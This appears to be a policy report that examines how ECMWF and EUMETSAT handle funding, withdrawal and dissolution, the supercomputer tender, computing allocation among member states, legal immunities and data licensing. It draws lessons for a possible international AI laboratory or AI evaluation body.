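A state that joins ECMWF late benefits from computers, software and scientific work that others have paid for, so it must make a one-off payment on top of its annual contribution. The Council sets the amount unanimously, and the new member can spread it over five years. By default, existing members benefit from this payment in proportion to what they have already paid. Without the charge, a government could save money by waiting until the others had built something useful.

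ECMWF's member states pay half of their annual contribution by 20 January and the rest by 1 June, or the whole sum by 20 March. ECMWF charges interest on late payments at the rate its British bank would charge it for a loan. Some states do pay late, and ECMWF earned £343,000 in interest from them in 2024, but at the end of the year members owed only £652,000, about 1% of annual contributions. If late payments leave ECMWF short of cash, the Director-General can borrow.

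A state loses its vote when its debts exceed its contributions for the current and previous years combined, which is a generous limit. A country that is due to contribute £1 million a year and pays nothing will owe £2 million after two years, which equals the limit but does not exceed it. It loses its vote only when it misses the first instalment of the third year. Even then, two-thirds of the other states can let it keep voting.

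The Convention has no intermediate penalty, such as cutting off a debtor's forecasts. The next step is expulsion, which needs the agreement of every other state that votes, so a single ally can prevent it. The system relies mainly on governments wanting to pay. EUMETSAT had to be flexible about payment from the start. In April 1987, less than a year after its own Convention came into force, its Council passed a resolution on taking out a loan to cover France's contributions, according to EUMETSAT's *Table des matières* (2026), a list of the Council's resolutions. At the same meeting, the Council gave several other members special terms of payment.

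### Leaving, and the one-fifth rule

A state can leave ECMWF without giving a reason, but its departure takes effect only at the end of the second financial year after the year in which it gives notice. A state that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2028. If it waited until January 2027, it would have to stay until the end of 2029.

It would also keep paying towards any commitment the Centre made before it left. Pensions are probably the largest of these. ECMWF's pension and medical obligations to its staff stood at £347.6 million at the end of 2024, and the Centre had invested only £110.5 million to meet them. The members guarantee the rest, which amounts to almost four years of their contributions. If the Council treated pensions as such a commitment, a departing state with a 15% share could owe about £36 million.

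A state that leaves ECMWF loses its rights to the Centre's assets. If the Centre loses property on that state's territory because of the departure, the state must compensate it. This obligation matters most to the countries that host the Centre's sites.

If departures raise the remaining states' contributions by one-fifth or more, the Centre closes unless those states vote to keep it. Suppose the members pay £60 million a year and states paying £10 million leave. The others must then pay £60 million instead of £50 million, which is 20% more. In general, if the departing states paid a fraction *s* of the total, the others' bills rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which reaches 1.2 when *s* is one-sixth, or about 16.67%.

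The table compares the provisional scale in the original treaty with CERN's current percentages.

| States leaving | Increase on the 1970s scale | Increase on CERN's 2026 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| France | 24.6% | 14.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19.99% | 17.7% |
| United Kingdom and Denmark | 22.9% | 20.4% |

On the 1970s scale, Britain fell just short of being able to trigger dissolution alone. Today only Germany probably could.

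When departures threaten ECMWF, it continues only if the remaining states agree by a double two-thirds majority. The departing states have no vote. If Germany left, any eight of the 22 remaining members could block that decision. Because closure is the default, a hesitant government could leave a weakened organisation by helping to block the vote, without giving notice itself.

The rule depends on how much the other states' contributions actually rise, so the Council could probably avoid triggering it by cutting the budget or using other income. One-sixth of the 2024 contributions was about £10.5 million, less than the Centre earned from sales that year. It can rely less on sales now because it stopped charging for the data itself in 2025.

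Closing the Centre would be expensive too. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by £181.0 million at the end of 2024, mainly because of pensions, and the members at the time of closure would have to cover any deficit. The gap is sensitive to interest rates and had been £237.3 million a year earlier. Still, governments have good reason to keep a working organisation open. Apart from Yugoslavia, which no longer exists, all the states that helped draft the treaty are members today.

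### Paying for AI the same way

The main drawback of ECMWF's funding model for a joint AI laboratory is that the budget changes slowly. To raise another £100 million a year for computing, a laboratory with ECMWF's level of contributions would have to increase every state's bill by about 160%. Germany's would rise from roughly £13 million to £33 million.

Even after approval, a machine can take years to arrive. ECMWF signed the contract for a new supercomputer in December 2019, but the lease began only in April 2023. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, released two new generations of its data-centre chips in that time. A laboratory could reduce the problem by renting computing from several suppliers on short contracts, or by setting aside money to replace chips. Either way, governments would have to approve money before knowing exactly what it would buy.

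An evaluation body would fit this kind of budget much better. It would spend most of its money on skilled staff, whose cost rises gradually, and it could rent machines for large tests. A country the size of Estonia would pay about £100,000 a year, less than the cost of employing two good engineers, and get the results of a whole team.

Joint AI laboratories and evaluation bodies both risk free-riding. Anyone can now use ECMWF's forecast data for free, but its members still have reasons to pay, including votes in the Council and access to a quarter of its computing power. If an AI laboratory published its models, non-members could use them as easily as members. An evaluation body's public warnings would protect non-members too. It could reserve detailed results, training courses and early access to findings for members, but it should not withhold an urgent warning to make a non-member pay.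 Any charge for late joiners would have to be low enough that joining was still worthwhile.

Governments may also prefer to spend the money on a company of their own. This can affect a shared budget when members choose how much to contribute, as they do for most European Space Agency programmes. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom together cut their 2025 contributions to the agency by €430 million, according to European Spaceflight's *Germany, Italy, and the UK Slash ESA Contributions by €430M* (2025). Increases elsewhere limited the fall in the agency's total budget to €110 million. A Member State of ECMWF cannot reduce its payments in this way, but the same governments might decline to join an AI laboratory if the scale made membership expensive enough.

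The space agency keeps members interested by placing contracts in each country in proportion to what it pays. Alta Grove's *Launchers, secure comms, LEO PNT* reports that Spain's minister defended this principle, while the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, said Europe should give it up. ECMWF's rules forbid it to discriminate between members' nationals when awarding contracts. An AI laboratory with that rule could choose the best supplier, but a minister would find it hard to explain why national taxes were paying a foreign competitor. If the laboratory instead guaranteed each country a share of the contracts, it might have to divide the training of one model among companies chosen partly by nationality.

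A single outside funder would create a different risk for an evaluation body, because an AI company that paid for a large share of the testing would have a direct interest in the results. The EU, by contrast, gains nothing if ECMWF's forecasts are wrong. ECMWF's rule that funders must bear the cost of their projects would not solve this problem. The body would need enough money from its members to keep its main tests running if an outside funder withdrew.

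A small group would need a different dissolution rule. If six states paid equal shares and one left, the others' contributions would rise by a fifth, enough to trigger dissolution. With fewer members, the increase would be larger. The founders of an AI consortium could set a higher threshold or let the organisation continue unless its members voted to close it.

They would also have to decide what a departing state may keep. Under ECMWF's Convention, a state that leaves loses its rights to the Centre's assets, which is enough when the main product is a forecast that will soon be out of date. But a government that had copied an AI model's parameters could keep using them for years, and might pass them to a competing company. The treaty would need to require the departing state to delete its copies, and the other members could not easily check that it had.

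## How the shared supercomputer is bought and divided

ECMWF rents its supercomputer. A company supplies the machine, maintains it and takes it away at the end of a contract that usually lasts four or five years. In a request for information to suppliers, ECMWF (2024) said it normally pays in equal annual instalments because its budgets work the same way. The French company Atos supplies the current machine under a four-year contract that Meteorological Technology International put at €80 million.

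### From business case to better forecast

ECMWF's strategy for 2016 to 2025 called for ensemble forecasts with grid points about 10 km apart instead of 18 km, which needed a much more powerful computer than the Cray it was using. In December 2017 the Council approved an increase of about 75% in the computing budget, according to Hawkins and Weger's *HPC2020*. The states therefore set the budget before any company had made an offer, and ECMWF asked bidders for as much performance as the money would buy.

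A supercomputer's advertised speed is a poor guide to how quickly it will produce a forecast, because weather programs spend much of their time moving data between processors and storage. ECMWF therefore based its two benchmarks on its own work. One imitated the daily forecast, which must finish by a deadline, at the finer resolutions that ECMWF might use in future. The other imitated a typical research load, where the number of experiments completed matters more than the speed of any one experiment. Both required the machine to read and write full operational datasets.

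The tender opened in November 2018 and closed in March 2019. ECMWF's criteria for judging the bids included price, risk, environmental impact and quality of support. Committees of the Member States reviewed the outcome, and in December 2019 the Council authorised the Director-General to sign the contract. The Atos machine was expected to deliver about five times the performance of the Cray on ECMWF's benchmarks, with about four times as many processor cores.

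ECMWF planned to test the machine before relying on it. Testing would start with five days in the factory, where the supplier, Atos, had plenty of engineers to fix faults, and continue after delivery. Atos then had to meet reliability targets for 30 days. Meanwhile, the old and new machines ran side by side because ECMWF had to keep forecasting while it moved its programs.

Hawkins and Weger expected the new machine to take over in September 2021. It did so on 18 October 2022, and ECMWF shut down the Cray two weeks later, according to a presentation by ECMWF's computing team. The finer ensemble forecasts followed in June 2023, five and a half years after the Council approved the money for them.

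### Choosing a replacement in the middle of an AI boom

The Atos contract now runs until the end of October 2027, and ECMWF has been working on a replacement since early 2024.

| Step | Atos machine | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides on funding | December 2017 | Planned for December 2024 |
| Tender opens | November 2018 | October 2025 |
| Tender closes | March 2019 | February 2026 |
| Contract | Approved December 2019 | Planned for December 2026 |
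| Takes over daily forecasts | October 2022 | Planned for 2027 |

The funding decision was delayed. In mid-2025 Florence Rabier, then Director-General, still counted it among the tasks for her last six months, according to AlphaGalileo's *Next Director-General of ECMWF will drive innovation and collaboration across 35 nations*. The tender notice reproduced in Tenderbase's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* (2025) gives a contract period of 17 December 2026 to October 2032.

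Under the original timetable, the Council was due to approve a contract in mid-2026. When it met that June, it discussed how much computing ECMWF would need and the risks of having too little, but ECMWF (2026) reported no contract. The same month, ECMWF publicly asked its 35 Member and Co-operating States to invest. In ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts*, Director-General Florian Pappenberger argued that maintaining a capability is far more effective than rebuilding it later. The Council next meets on 8 and 9 December 2026, just before the planned start date.

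A further delay would hold back improvements to the forecasts, because ECMWF has linked the next main scientific upgrade of its physics-based model to the new machine. The forecasts themselves would continue, because ECMWF can extend the Atos contract by a month or a quarter at a time, according to Stotles' *ECMWF/ITT/2025/380 Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility*.

The biggest change from the previous tender is the weight ECMWF gives to AI. ECMWF's *ITT380 Benchmarking* (2025) proposed to score each bid as

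F = F_sim^α × F_ai^(1−α)

where F_sim measures how much faster the new machine runs the physics-based model than the current one does, and F_ai measures its speed on AI work against a reference that ECMWF supplies. The physics score must reach at least 1.5. ECMWF expected to set α between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.25, a bidder that doubled its AI score would raise its total by 68%, while one that doubled its physics score would raise it by only 19%. Once a bidder has met the minimum for physics, it therefore does best to spend the rest of the money on chips for AI.

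Bidders could suggest improvements to ECMWF's code until two weeks before the tender opened, but their competitors could then use the same improvements. This kept the competition focused on hardware and gave ECMWF faster programs whoever won.

The weakness of this method is that the AI programs change during the tender. ECMWF first sent suppliers its AI forecasting model, AIFS, as a benchmark in March 2024. By August 2025 it had changed the model's internal design, according to ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF) Clarifications* (2025). A weather model still has to predict the same wind and rain, so the new design probably needs similar hardware. A joint AI laboratory could not assume that its new models would need similar hardware, so it would do better to test bids on several kinds of model and negotiate an option to add other hardware later. ECMWF's contract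 with Atos includes such an option for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run.

### Why the daily forecast comes first

About a quarter of the machine's capacity goes to forecasts with a deadline and a quarter to the Member States. ECMWF's researchers get the rest, which they use mostly to develop the next version of the forecasting system.

Forecasts have priority because they lose their value quickly, and national weather services need them at the same times every day. Starting a forecast late also affects more people than starting a research experiment late, because it delays every weather service that depends on the forecast. ECMWF allows a safety margin of no more than 30 minutes between finishing a forecast and sending it out.

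ECMWF runs forecasts and research on the same clusters. Reserving part of the machine for forecasts could guarantee that they finish on time, but that part would stand idle between runs. The machine consists of four clusters that can each work independently, and at busy times the forecasts may spread over two of them. When the forecasts finish, research jobs use the freed capacity. If one cluster breaks down or needs maintenance, the forecasts move to another. Michael Hawkins, who heads ECMWF's computing systems, argued in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Snell, 2026) that computing for weather forecasts "cannot be treated as a best-effort resource".

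Member States can get similar protection for their own urgent work. ECMWF runs and monitors about 17 such sets of jobs for them, with a technical set-up much like the one for its own forecasts.

A joint evaluation body would have deadlines too. If a company gave it two weeks to test a model before release, the tests would have to start at once, and the body could pause its research to free up chips for them. In a joint laboratory, no work would so clearly come first. Its researchers, its members and the team training its main model would all want the same chips, and any of them could reasonably call their work urgent.

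### Dividing the states' quarter

ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025) reserve at least 25% of the supercomputer for the Member States, at no extra charge. Up to 10% of that share goes to Special Projects, which are research proposals that compete for computing time. ECMWF divides the rest of the share among the states, 35% equally and 65% in proportion to what they pay. The Council last amended its rules for sharing the computer in December 2024.

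If the Special Projects take their full tenth, a state's share of the whole machine is

share = 0.25 × 0.90 × (0.35/*N* + 0.65*c*)

where *N* is the number of states and *c* is the state's share of contributions. With 23 states, one that pays 20% of the contributions gets 0.225 × (0.0152 + 0.13), or about 3.27% of the machine. The table also converts the shares into nodes, the 7,680 separate computers, with 128 cores each, that do most of the machine's work.

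| Share of contributions | Share of the machine | Nodes running all year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.27% | 251 |
| 10% | 1.80% | 139 |
| 4.35% | 0.98% | 75 |
| 1% | 0.49% | 38 |
| 0.1% | 0.36% | 27 |

The largest payer in the table contributes 200 times as much as the smallest but gets only about nine times the computing. States that pay less than 1/*N* of the total, here 4.35%, get more computing than they would under a purely proportional split, and states that pay more get less.

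The smallest states get roughly their whole contribution back in computing, and they receive the forecasts as well. On the 2024 figures, a state with a 0.1% share pays about £63,000 a year and gets 0.36% of the machine, which is worth about €71,000 a year at the Atos contract price. A state with a 20% share contributes about £12.5 million and gets computing worth about €650,000, so it has to value the forecasts themselves, or the wider cooperation, to think its money well spent.

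States cannot save up their computing time. They are supposed to use it evenly through the year, and when demand is very heavy ECMWF may limit a state to twice its normal monthly amount. Unused time goes back to ECMWF. These rules make sense because the machine loses value every month whether or not anyone uses it. They also stop a state from leaving its share until December and then crowding out everyone else.

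Scientists can also get time on the supercomputer through Special Projects, for which they apply through their national weather service. ECMWF and its Scientific Advisory Committee assess the proposals, and the Council gives final approval each December. According to ECMWF's *Special Project application*, a project can last up to three years and use at most 8% of the time available to Special Projects in any year. In 2025 that maximum was equivalent to running between 14 and 15 nodes all year, more than half as much computing as the countries that pay least each get in total. ECMWF holds back a fifth of the Special Project time for late applicants and for projects that use up their allocation.

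According to an older ECMWF article, between 70 and 100 Special Projects ran at a time, including a study of how sea ice fractures, and they were the only part of the states' allocation that ECMWF and its committees reviewed. The states decide for themselves how to use the other 90%, which saves paperwork in weather research. The same rule in an AI laboratory would let members train models on shared equipment without anyone else knowing what the models were for.

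The Council made a separate rule for the GPUs that ECMWF bought in 2024 for machine learning. ECMWF gets 50%, the Member States get 25% for their own use, and the last 25% goes to the states for a joint machine-learning project, in which 17 national weather services now take part. Pooling this last share helps because a few GPUs are of limited use alone. If there were 128 GPUs, for example, the project would get 32. Divided among 23 states, that would be fewer than one and a half each, but together the states could use all 32 to train one model.

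### Many small jobs and one large one

ECMWF can divide its computer so finely because weather work consists of many small jobs. Users submitted about 900,000 jobs a day in 2025, according to ECMWF. Hawkins and Weger found that jobs needing fewer than 8,000 cores, about 3% of the earlier Cray system, consumed 90% of that system's resources. Even the members of an ensemble forecast can run separately, so one slow run need not delay the others.

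To train a large AI model, by contrast, developers spread the model and its training data over thousands of chips, which all work on the same step. After each of many thousands of steps, the chips exchange results and adjust the model before they begin the next, so one slow chip or poor connection can delay the whole run. If half the chips go to other users, training takes about twice as long.

ECMWF's tender for the new machine sets different requirements for everyday AI forecasting and large-scale training. The forecasting GPUs must be in two groups on separate networks, so that one group keeps running if the other fails. The training GPUs must all share one network. Splitting a computer makes a daily service more reliable, but it also limits the size of the models that anyone can train on it. The training GPUs can be outside ECMWF's data centre, in a remote facility or a public cloud,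 according to lrvalstybe.lt's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)*, because training, unlike forecasting, can tolerate an interruption.

AI weather models are small compared with general AI models. The largest AI model in ECMWF's draft benchmarks has one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ECMWF trained an early 2024 version of AIFS on 64 GPUs in about a week, or 10,752 GPU-hours. The main Atos machine included 128 GPUs of the same generation as its processors, so ECMWF could train a model of this size on half of the machine's GPUs.

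No small Member State could do the same with its own allocation. If the Council's formula applied to those 128 GPUs, a state paying 0.1% would get about 4,000 GPU-hours a year and need more than two and a half years to train the model once. A state paying 20% would get about 36,600 hours, enough for three runs. But at busy times it could use no more than twice its monthly allowance, or 6,100 hours, so it could not finish a run within one month. To finish in a week, it would have to start a few days before the end of a month and use the next month's allowance for the rest.

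### What a small state could train or test

If a joint AI laboratory divided a cluster of 10,000 modern GPUs by ECMWF's formula, the smallest payer would get about 36 of them and a member paying 20% of the contributions would get about 327. A training run that needed the whole cluster for 90 days would take about 68 years on the smallest share and about 7.5 years on the larger one, even if the chips worked just as efficiently in small groups.

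| Share used | GPUs | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 10,000 | 90 days |
| All 23 states' allocations together | 2,250 | 400 days |
| A 20% payer | 327 | 7.5 years |
| A 0.1% payer | 36 | 69 years |

Even the largest payer could not train such a model alone before it was out of date. A state with 36 GPUs could still train a model with eight billion parameters on about nine trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a year, if each GPU performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The state could download a model of that size for free, and it would fit on a good laptop.

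Adapting an existing model would be a better use of the time. By the same rule of thumb, further training of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on a billion tokens of, for example, Estonian legal texts would take about eight hours on the same chips. Universities and ministries could do a lot of this work with a share too small for building a frontier model.

Testing is even easier to divide, because each attempt at a task can run separately. Suppose a large open-weight model needs eight GPUs per copy, and each copy produces 1,000 tokens a second while working on many attempts at once. The state could run four copies, which would produce about 350 million tokens a day. If one attempt at a difficult hacking task took a million tokens, the state could make about 350 attempts a day, enough to measure a success rate fairly well. If other users needed the machine, the tests could stop and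 resume later.

The state's GPUs would help much less with closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. The company normally runs the model on its own machines, so evaluators need its permission and enough paid or free access to complete their tests. An evaluation body would first have to negotiate that access with the company, and could then divide it among its members by a formula like ECMWF's.

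A joint laboratory that wanted to build large models would have to put the main training run first, as the common product, as ECMWF does with the daily forecast. ECMWF's forecasts leave about three-quarters of its machine for other work, but a large training run might take nearly all of the laboratory's machine for months, leaving members little or no computing of their own. To make up for this, the laboratory could later give them a share of the finished model's use, measured in tokens and divided by the 35/65 formula. A small state would then get a modest amount of time on a strong model, which is probably worth more to it than 36 GPUs.

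Governments are already prepared to share larger machines than ECMWF's. In August 2026, EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, awarded a €387.8 million contract for a machine called LUMI-AI (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). That is nearly five times the price of the Atos contract. The Czech Republic is contributing €7.37 million, or about 1.9% of that sum (IT4Innovations, 2026, *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers*). LUMI-AI will serve researchers, companies and startups from many countries. If its operators give each of them a regular share, most users will be satisfied, but none will have enough of the machine to train a very large model.

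## Host countries and legal immunity

ECMWF's supercomputer stands in Bologna, in a building that belongs to the Emilia-Romagna region. A country's police, courts and tax office normally have power over any organisation on its soil. That power would give the host an advantage over ECMWF's other 22 members, because it could tax their contributions or confiscate the computer they pay for. ECMWF's Convention therefore has a Protocol that limits what national authorities may do to the organisation. ECMWF says this is meant to ensure that no state collects taxes at the other members' expense and that no member's laws take precedence over another's.

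### What the treaty protects

The Convention gives ECMWF legal personality in every Member State, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004) adds the protections in the table.

| Area | Protection | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The host's officials need the Director-General's consent to enter | Fire or another disaster that needs prompt action |
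| Archives | Authorities may not search or seize them | None listed |
| Lawsuits | National courts cannot try the Centre or enforce judgments against it | Waiver by the Council, road accidents, arbitration awards, claims on an employee's salary |
| Taxes | No direct taxes, and refunds on large purchases | Charges for public utilities |
| Imports and exports | No duties, bans or restrictions on goods strictly necessary for its work | Resale, which the host may regulate |
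| Staff | No trial for official acts, even after they leave, and no national income tax on salaries | Traffic offences, waiver by the Director-General |

These protections cover only official activities, so police can still arrest an ECMWF scientist for burglary. The Director-General must also waive an employee's immunity when it obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm the Centre's interests.

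Under the Protocol, the Centre is deemed to have waived its own immunity if a court or an opposing party requests a waiver and the Centre does not refuse within 15 days. The Convention sets no special majority for a waiver, so a simple majority of the Council seems to be enough.

ECMWF must co-operate "at all times" with national authorities on the administration of justice, police regulations, public health, labour inspection and "similar legislation". ECMWF's *Headquarters Agreement* (1997), the text of a 1977 agreement with Britain, requires officials who want to enter its Reading premises to send a request giving their reasons. The head of the Centre then decides whether to let them in and on what conditions.

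The *Agreement between the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany…* (2024), which covers ECMWF's Bonn office, obliges ECMWF to respect German laws and regulations despite its immunity. But if ECMWF broke one, German authorities could not use their normal means of enforcement.

Article 21 of the Protocol could undo much of this. Each Member State keeps the right to take "all precautionary measures necessary in the interests of its security", and the article does not specify who judges what is necessary. Governments have little reason to use that right with a weather centre.

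### How disputes go to arbitration

Immunity from lawsuits in national courts could leave people harmed by ECMWF without a remedy. *Arbitrating disputes with international organisations and some access to justice issues* (2024) points out that international courts are rarely open to such cases either, although an international organisation can still sue others in national courts.

ECMWF's Protocol provides for arbitration, in which the two sides choose private judges and accept their ruling. ECMWF must put an arbitration clause in its written contracts wherever it has immunity. People without a contract can also demand arbitration, for example if ECMWF damages their property. National courts can enforce the ruling.

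Under ECMWF's Convention, a government can take a dispute with ECMWF about the treaty to a three-member tribunal. Each side has two months to appoint a member, and those two members then have two months to choose a chair from a country that is not involved. If anyone misses a deadline, the President of the International Court of Justice makes the appointment, so neither side can block the case by refusing to take part. Forming the tribunal may still take four months.

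Employees cannot take disputes about their jobs to a German court, so ECMWF must maintain an appeals board that makes the final decision.

### From Reading to Bologna

ECMWF's computer hall in Reading was too small for its next supercomputer. According to the Italian bill to ratify the Bologna agreement (Senato della Repubblica, *Disegno di legge N. 2882*, 2017), Britain proposed other sites in 2015, but the Council found them technically and financially inadequate. The search for a new site had therefore begun before Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016.

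The Council opened a competition among the Member States, and Italy, Iceland, Finland, Luxembourg and Britain entered. According to Cineca's *ECMWF's new data centre*, a panel of experts and state representatives judged the bids on criteria including cost, technical quality, environmental impact and ability to deliver. The panel recommended Bologna.

At a meeting that ended on 1 March 2017, ECMWF's Council unanimously instructed the Director-General to negotiate with Italy. It kept the Finnish site, Kajaani, in reserve, so Italy knew that ECMWF could go elsewhere. The Council approved the agreement that June. Such agreements need unanimity, so any losing bidder could have blocked it.

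Italy offered ECMWF generous terms to host its data centre. It promised €4 million a year from 2019, about half of what ECMWF spent on water, gas and electricity in 2024. It also set aside €40 million to prepare the buildings, which the region lends to ECMWF free of charge. In return, the region gained a prominent tenant for a former tobacco factory that it was turning into a research campus. The data centre opened on 14 September 2021 (ECMWF, 2021).

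An AI consortium could expect similar offers, because governments compete hard for data centres and research jobs. Its members would also need to consider how each host might behave in a serious dispute, and a large subsidy could tempt them to overlook that.

### What Brexit changed

Britain belongs to ECMWF through the Convention, which does not require EU membership. When Britain left the EU, it therefore kept its vote, its obligation to pay and its access to forecasts. The headquarters stayed in Reading, where Britain is paying for a new building that ECMWF expects to be ready in 2027.

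Brexit did affect the work that the EU paid for. ECMWF announced in December 2020 that it had to move its EU activities, especially Copernicus, to a place "compatible with EU funding policies". ECMWF (2017) had warned Copernicus contractors that the programme's funding would end on 31 December 2020 and that it could not promise them work after that. Britain left the EU's single market on the same day, when its transition period ended.

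Nine countries competed for the new office, which The Independent reported would bring up to 250 jobs. The Council chose Bonn on 9 December 2020. ECMWF kept its role in Copernicus and made Bonn the centre of its EU work. It planned to have 130 staff there by the end of 2023, and the office has since grown well past that number. Germany has promised a rent-free campus with offices for up to 360 people and will pay the running costs for the first five years. It aims to hand over the campus in spring 2027, about a year later than ECMWF first expected.

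The EU's funding conditions were enough to move a large part of the organisation to another country, though no treaty rule required it. A joint AI laboratory with British or Swiss members could face the same pressure if it relied on EU grants. It could avoid a later move by putting any EU-funded work in an EU country from the start.

### What immunity would do for AI

Suppose a joint AI laboratory had the same Protocol, and a newly elected government in its host country wanted the laboratory's best model for its intelligence service. The government could not lawfully enter the building without consent, confiscate the machines or prosecute staff for refusing to help. The model's parameters would probably count as archives. EUMETSAT's equivalent text, published in the Irish Treaty Series as *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), defines archives to include computer programs and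 data recordings. A national laboratory would not have these protections from its own government.

Article 21 could defeat this protection. A frontier model can help to find security holes in the host's computers or those of other countries, so the host could plausibly describe taking control of the model as a security precaution. The other members could go to arbitration, but the host might copy the model before a tribunal formed. An AI treaty should leave this clause out or state that it never permits entry or seizure.

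The same immunity would keep out national safety inspectors. An inspector who suspected the laboratory of training a dangerous model would have to ask the Director-General for permission to enter, and the Director-General might have approved the training. The inspector could argue that AI safety law counts as "similar legislation" to public health and labour inspection, but under the Reading rules the head of the organisation would still decide. The exception for disasters would not help much either, because a model can be dangerous long before anything visibly goes wrong. The treaty would need to give inspectors a right of entry.

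Immunity suits a joint evaluation body better. AI companies worry about losing secrets when they hand over an unreleased model. Inviolable archives would stop a rival from obtaining the model through a court order against the evaluators. A company that disliked its test results could not sue the body or its staff in a national court. If a careless test cost the company money, it could still seek compensation through arbitration.

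Under its Protocol, EUMETSAT has no immunity for commercial activities. ECMWF's Protocol has no such exception, although the Centre sells some of its products and services. With an exception like EUMETSAT's, customers could sue a laboratory that sells its models as easily as any other supplier, while its research would stay protected.

### Whether the EU AI Act would apply

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, would very probably apply to a joint laboratory that released a model in the EU. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines providers to include any public authority, agency "or other body" that develops a model and places it on the market, even free of charge. A headquarters in Britain would not exempt the laboratory, because the Act also covers providers outside the EU.

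The EU's AI Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement and judicial co-operation with the EU or its members, and only if they offer adequate safeguards. Lawmakers would probably not have needed this exemption if international organisations were already outside the Act.

Two other exemptions would matter more to a laboratory. The Act does not cover models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and it does not cover research and testing before a model's release. Much of the laboratory's work would fall outside the Act, including the stage when researchers would first discover that a model was dangerous.

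Enforcing the EU's AI Act against the laboratory would be harder still. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models and can fine them, but it depends on national authorities to collect an unpaid fine. If those authorities had to respect an immunity like ECMWF's, they could not seize the laboratory's money. The Commission might reply that the EU had never signed the laboratory's treaty and was not bound by it. The outcome is hard to predict, so the founders would do better to settle the matter in advance, which they could do by accepting the Act in the treaty and waiving immunity from enforcement of the Commission's decisions. EU governments would have a strong reason to agree, because EU law limits their freedom to sign new treaties that conflict with it.

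Regulators would have more power over the laboratory's users than over the laboratory itself. A hospital or software company that built a product on the model would have no immunity, so a national authority could order it to stop.

### What immunity cannot stop

A host government could put pressure on a laboratory without entering the building, most obviously by cutting off its electricity. Britain promised only its "best endeavours" to keep ECMWF supplied, and the same priority in a shortage as its own weather service. In Bonn, ECMWF has the same priority as a top-level federal authority. These promises help in a power shortage, but neither guarantees supply if the government itself wants the computer off. A cluster of 10,000 modern GPUs needs roughly 15 megawatts, which would be hard to generate on site for the months a tribunal might take to decide the case.

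ECMWF's Protocol gives only partial protection against export controls. It exempts the goods the Centre needs from import and export bans, so a Member State could not lawfully use such a ban to block a shipment of chips to the Centre. But the Protocol binds only Member States. Nvidia and its main rival, AMD, are American companies, and the United States could forbid them to sell to a European laboratory or restrict who may use the chips. The exemption also covers only goods that the Centre itself imports or exports. If a laboratory rented its machine, as ECMWF does, the supplier might be the importer and have no exemption.

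The supplier could also withhold maintenance. ECMWF relies on its suppliers' specialists, some of whom work in the Bologna data centre. If a government ordered a laboratory's supplier to withdraw its staff and stop sending spare parts, the laboratory's immunity would not protect the supplier. The laboratory might eventually win compensation, but its chips would keep failing in the meantime. It could stock spare parts and train its own engineers in advance, but it would still depend on the manufacturer for some repairs and software updates.

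Hosts also control their borders. In Germany, European and national law governs the entry of ECMWF's staff, although the government must issue any visas free of charge and as soon as possible. Britain may refuse entry to an employee as long as it tells the head of ECMWF why. Under similar terms, the host of a joint AI laboratory could keep out a few foreign engineers on whom a training run depended.

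Spreading the work over several countries gives some protection. Germany could disrupt ECMWF's Copernicus work by pressuring the Bonn office, but it could not switch off the forecasts. Italy could, because all four clusters of the supercomputer are in Bologna. A joint AI laboratory could keep a copy of its models in a second member country, with enough chips to run them there, so that members would still have a working model if the main host cut the power. Protecting a training run this way would require a second full-size cluster, which would roughly double the hardware cost.

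## How EUMETSAT decides who receives satellite data, and when

The newest Meteosat satellites scan Europe and Africa every ten minutes. Under the Data Policy, which EUMETSAT (2025) last amended on 25 November 2025, anyone may use one of those images each hour free of charge as soon as it is ready. The other five are free of charge once they are an hour old. Until then, the licence limits what many users may do with them, and some users have to pay. A joint AI laboratory that kept its models on its own machines would face similar choices about who could use them, for what purpose and how soon.

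### Core and Recommended data

EUMETSAT's Council divides the organisation's data into "core" and "recommended", terms taken from a 2021 resolution of the World Meteorological Organization. Core data are free to everyone under CC-BY-4.0, a standard licence that allows any use, including resale, as long as the user credits the source. Users of recommended data need a licence from EUMETSAT and sometimes have to pay a fee.

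The hourly Meteosat images are Core. So are the products that EUMETSAT and its partner centres calculate from the raw measurements, such as maps of rainfall or sea ice. For the polar-orbiting Metop satellites, the Council decides instrument by instrument. Data from IASI, which measures temperature and humidity at different heights, are now Core, but were Recommended under the previous policy, adopted two years earlier (EUMETSAT, 2023). Data from ASCAT, which measures wind over the sea, still need a licence but are free.

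Meteosat data can cost money only while it is fresh. EUMETSAT (2021) set the limit at three hours in a 2020 licence for ECMWF, and by October 2023 the limit was one hour.

The fees bring in very little. EUMETSAT's sales of every kind came to €1.45 million in 2024, or 0.2% of its operating revenue, according to its annual report. EUMETSAT does not break the figure down, but even if all of it had come from weather companies paying €8,000 each, there would have been only about 180 of them. The fees probably matter more for treating competitors equally than for the income.

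### One image, five recipients

Suppose a Meteosat satellite scans a line of thunderstorms over the Mediterranean at 14:10. This is not the hourly image, so it is Recommended.

| Recipient | Permitted use in the first hour | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| France's weather service (member) | Official duty | None |
| Israel's weather service (non-member) | Official duty | €100,000 |
| A university researcher | Non-commercial research | None |
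| ECMWF | Its own work under its Convention | None |
| A company that sells storm warnings | Commercial services | €8,000 |

From 15:10 all five can use the image for any purpose without paying, but they still may not pass on the raw data.

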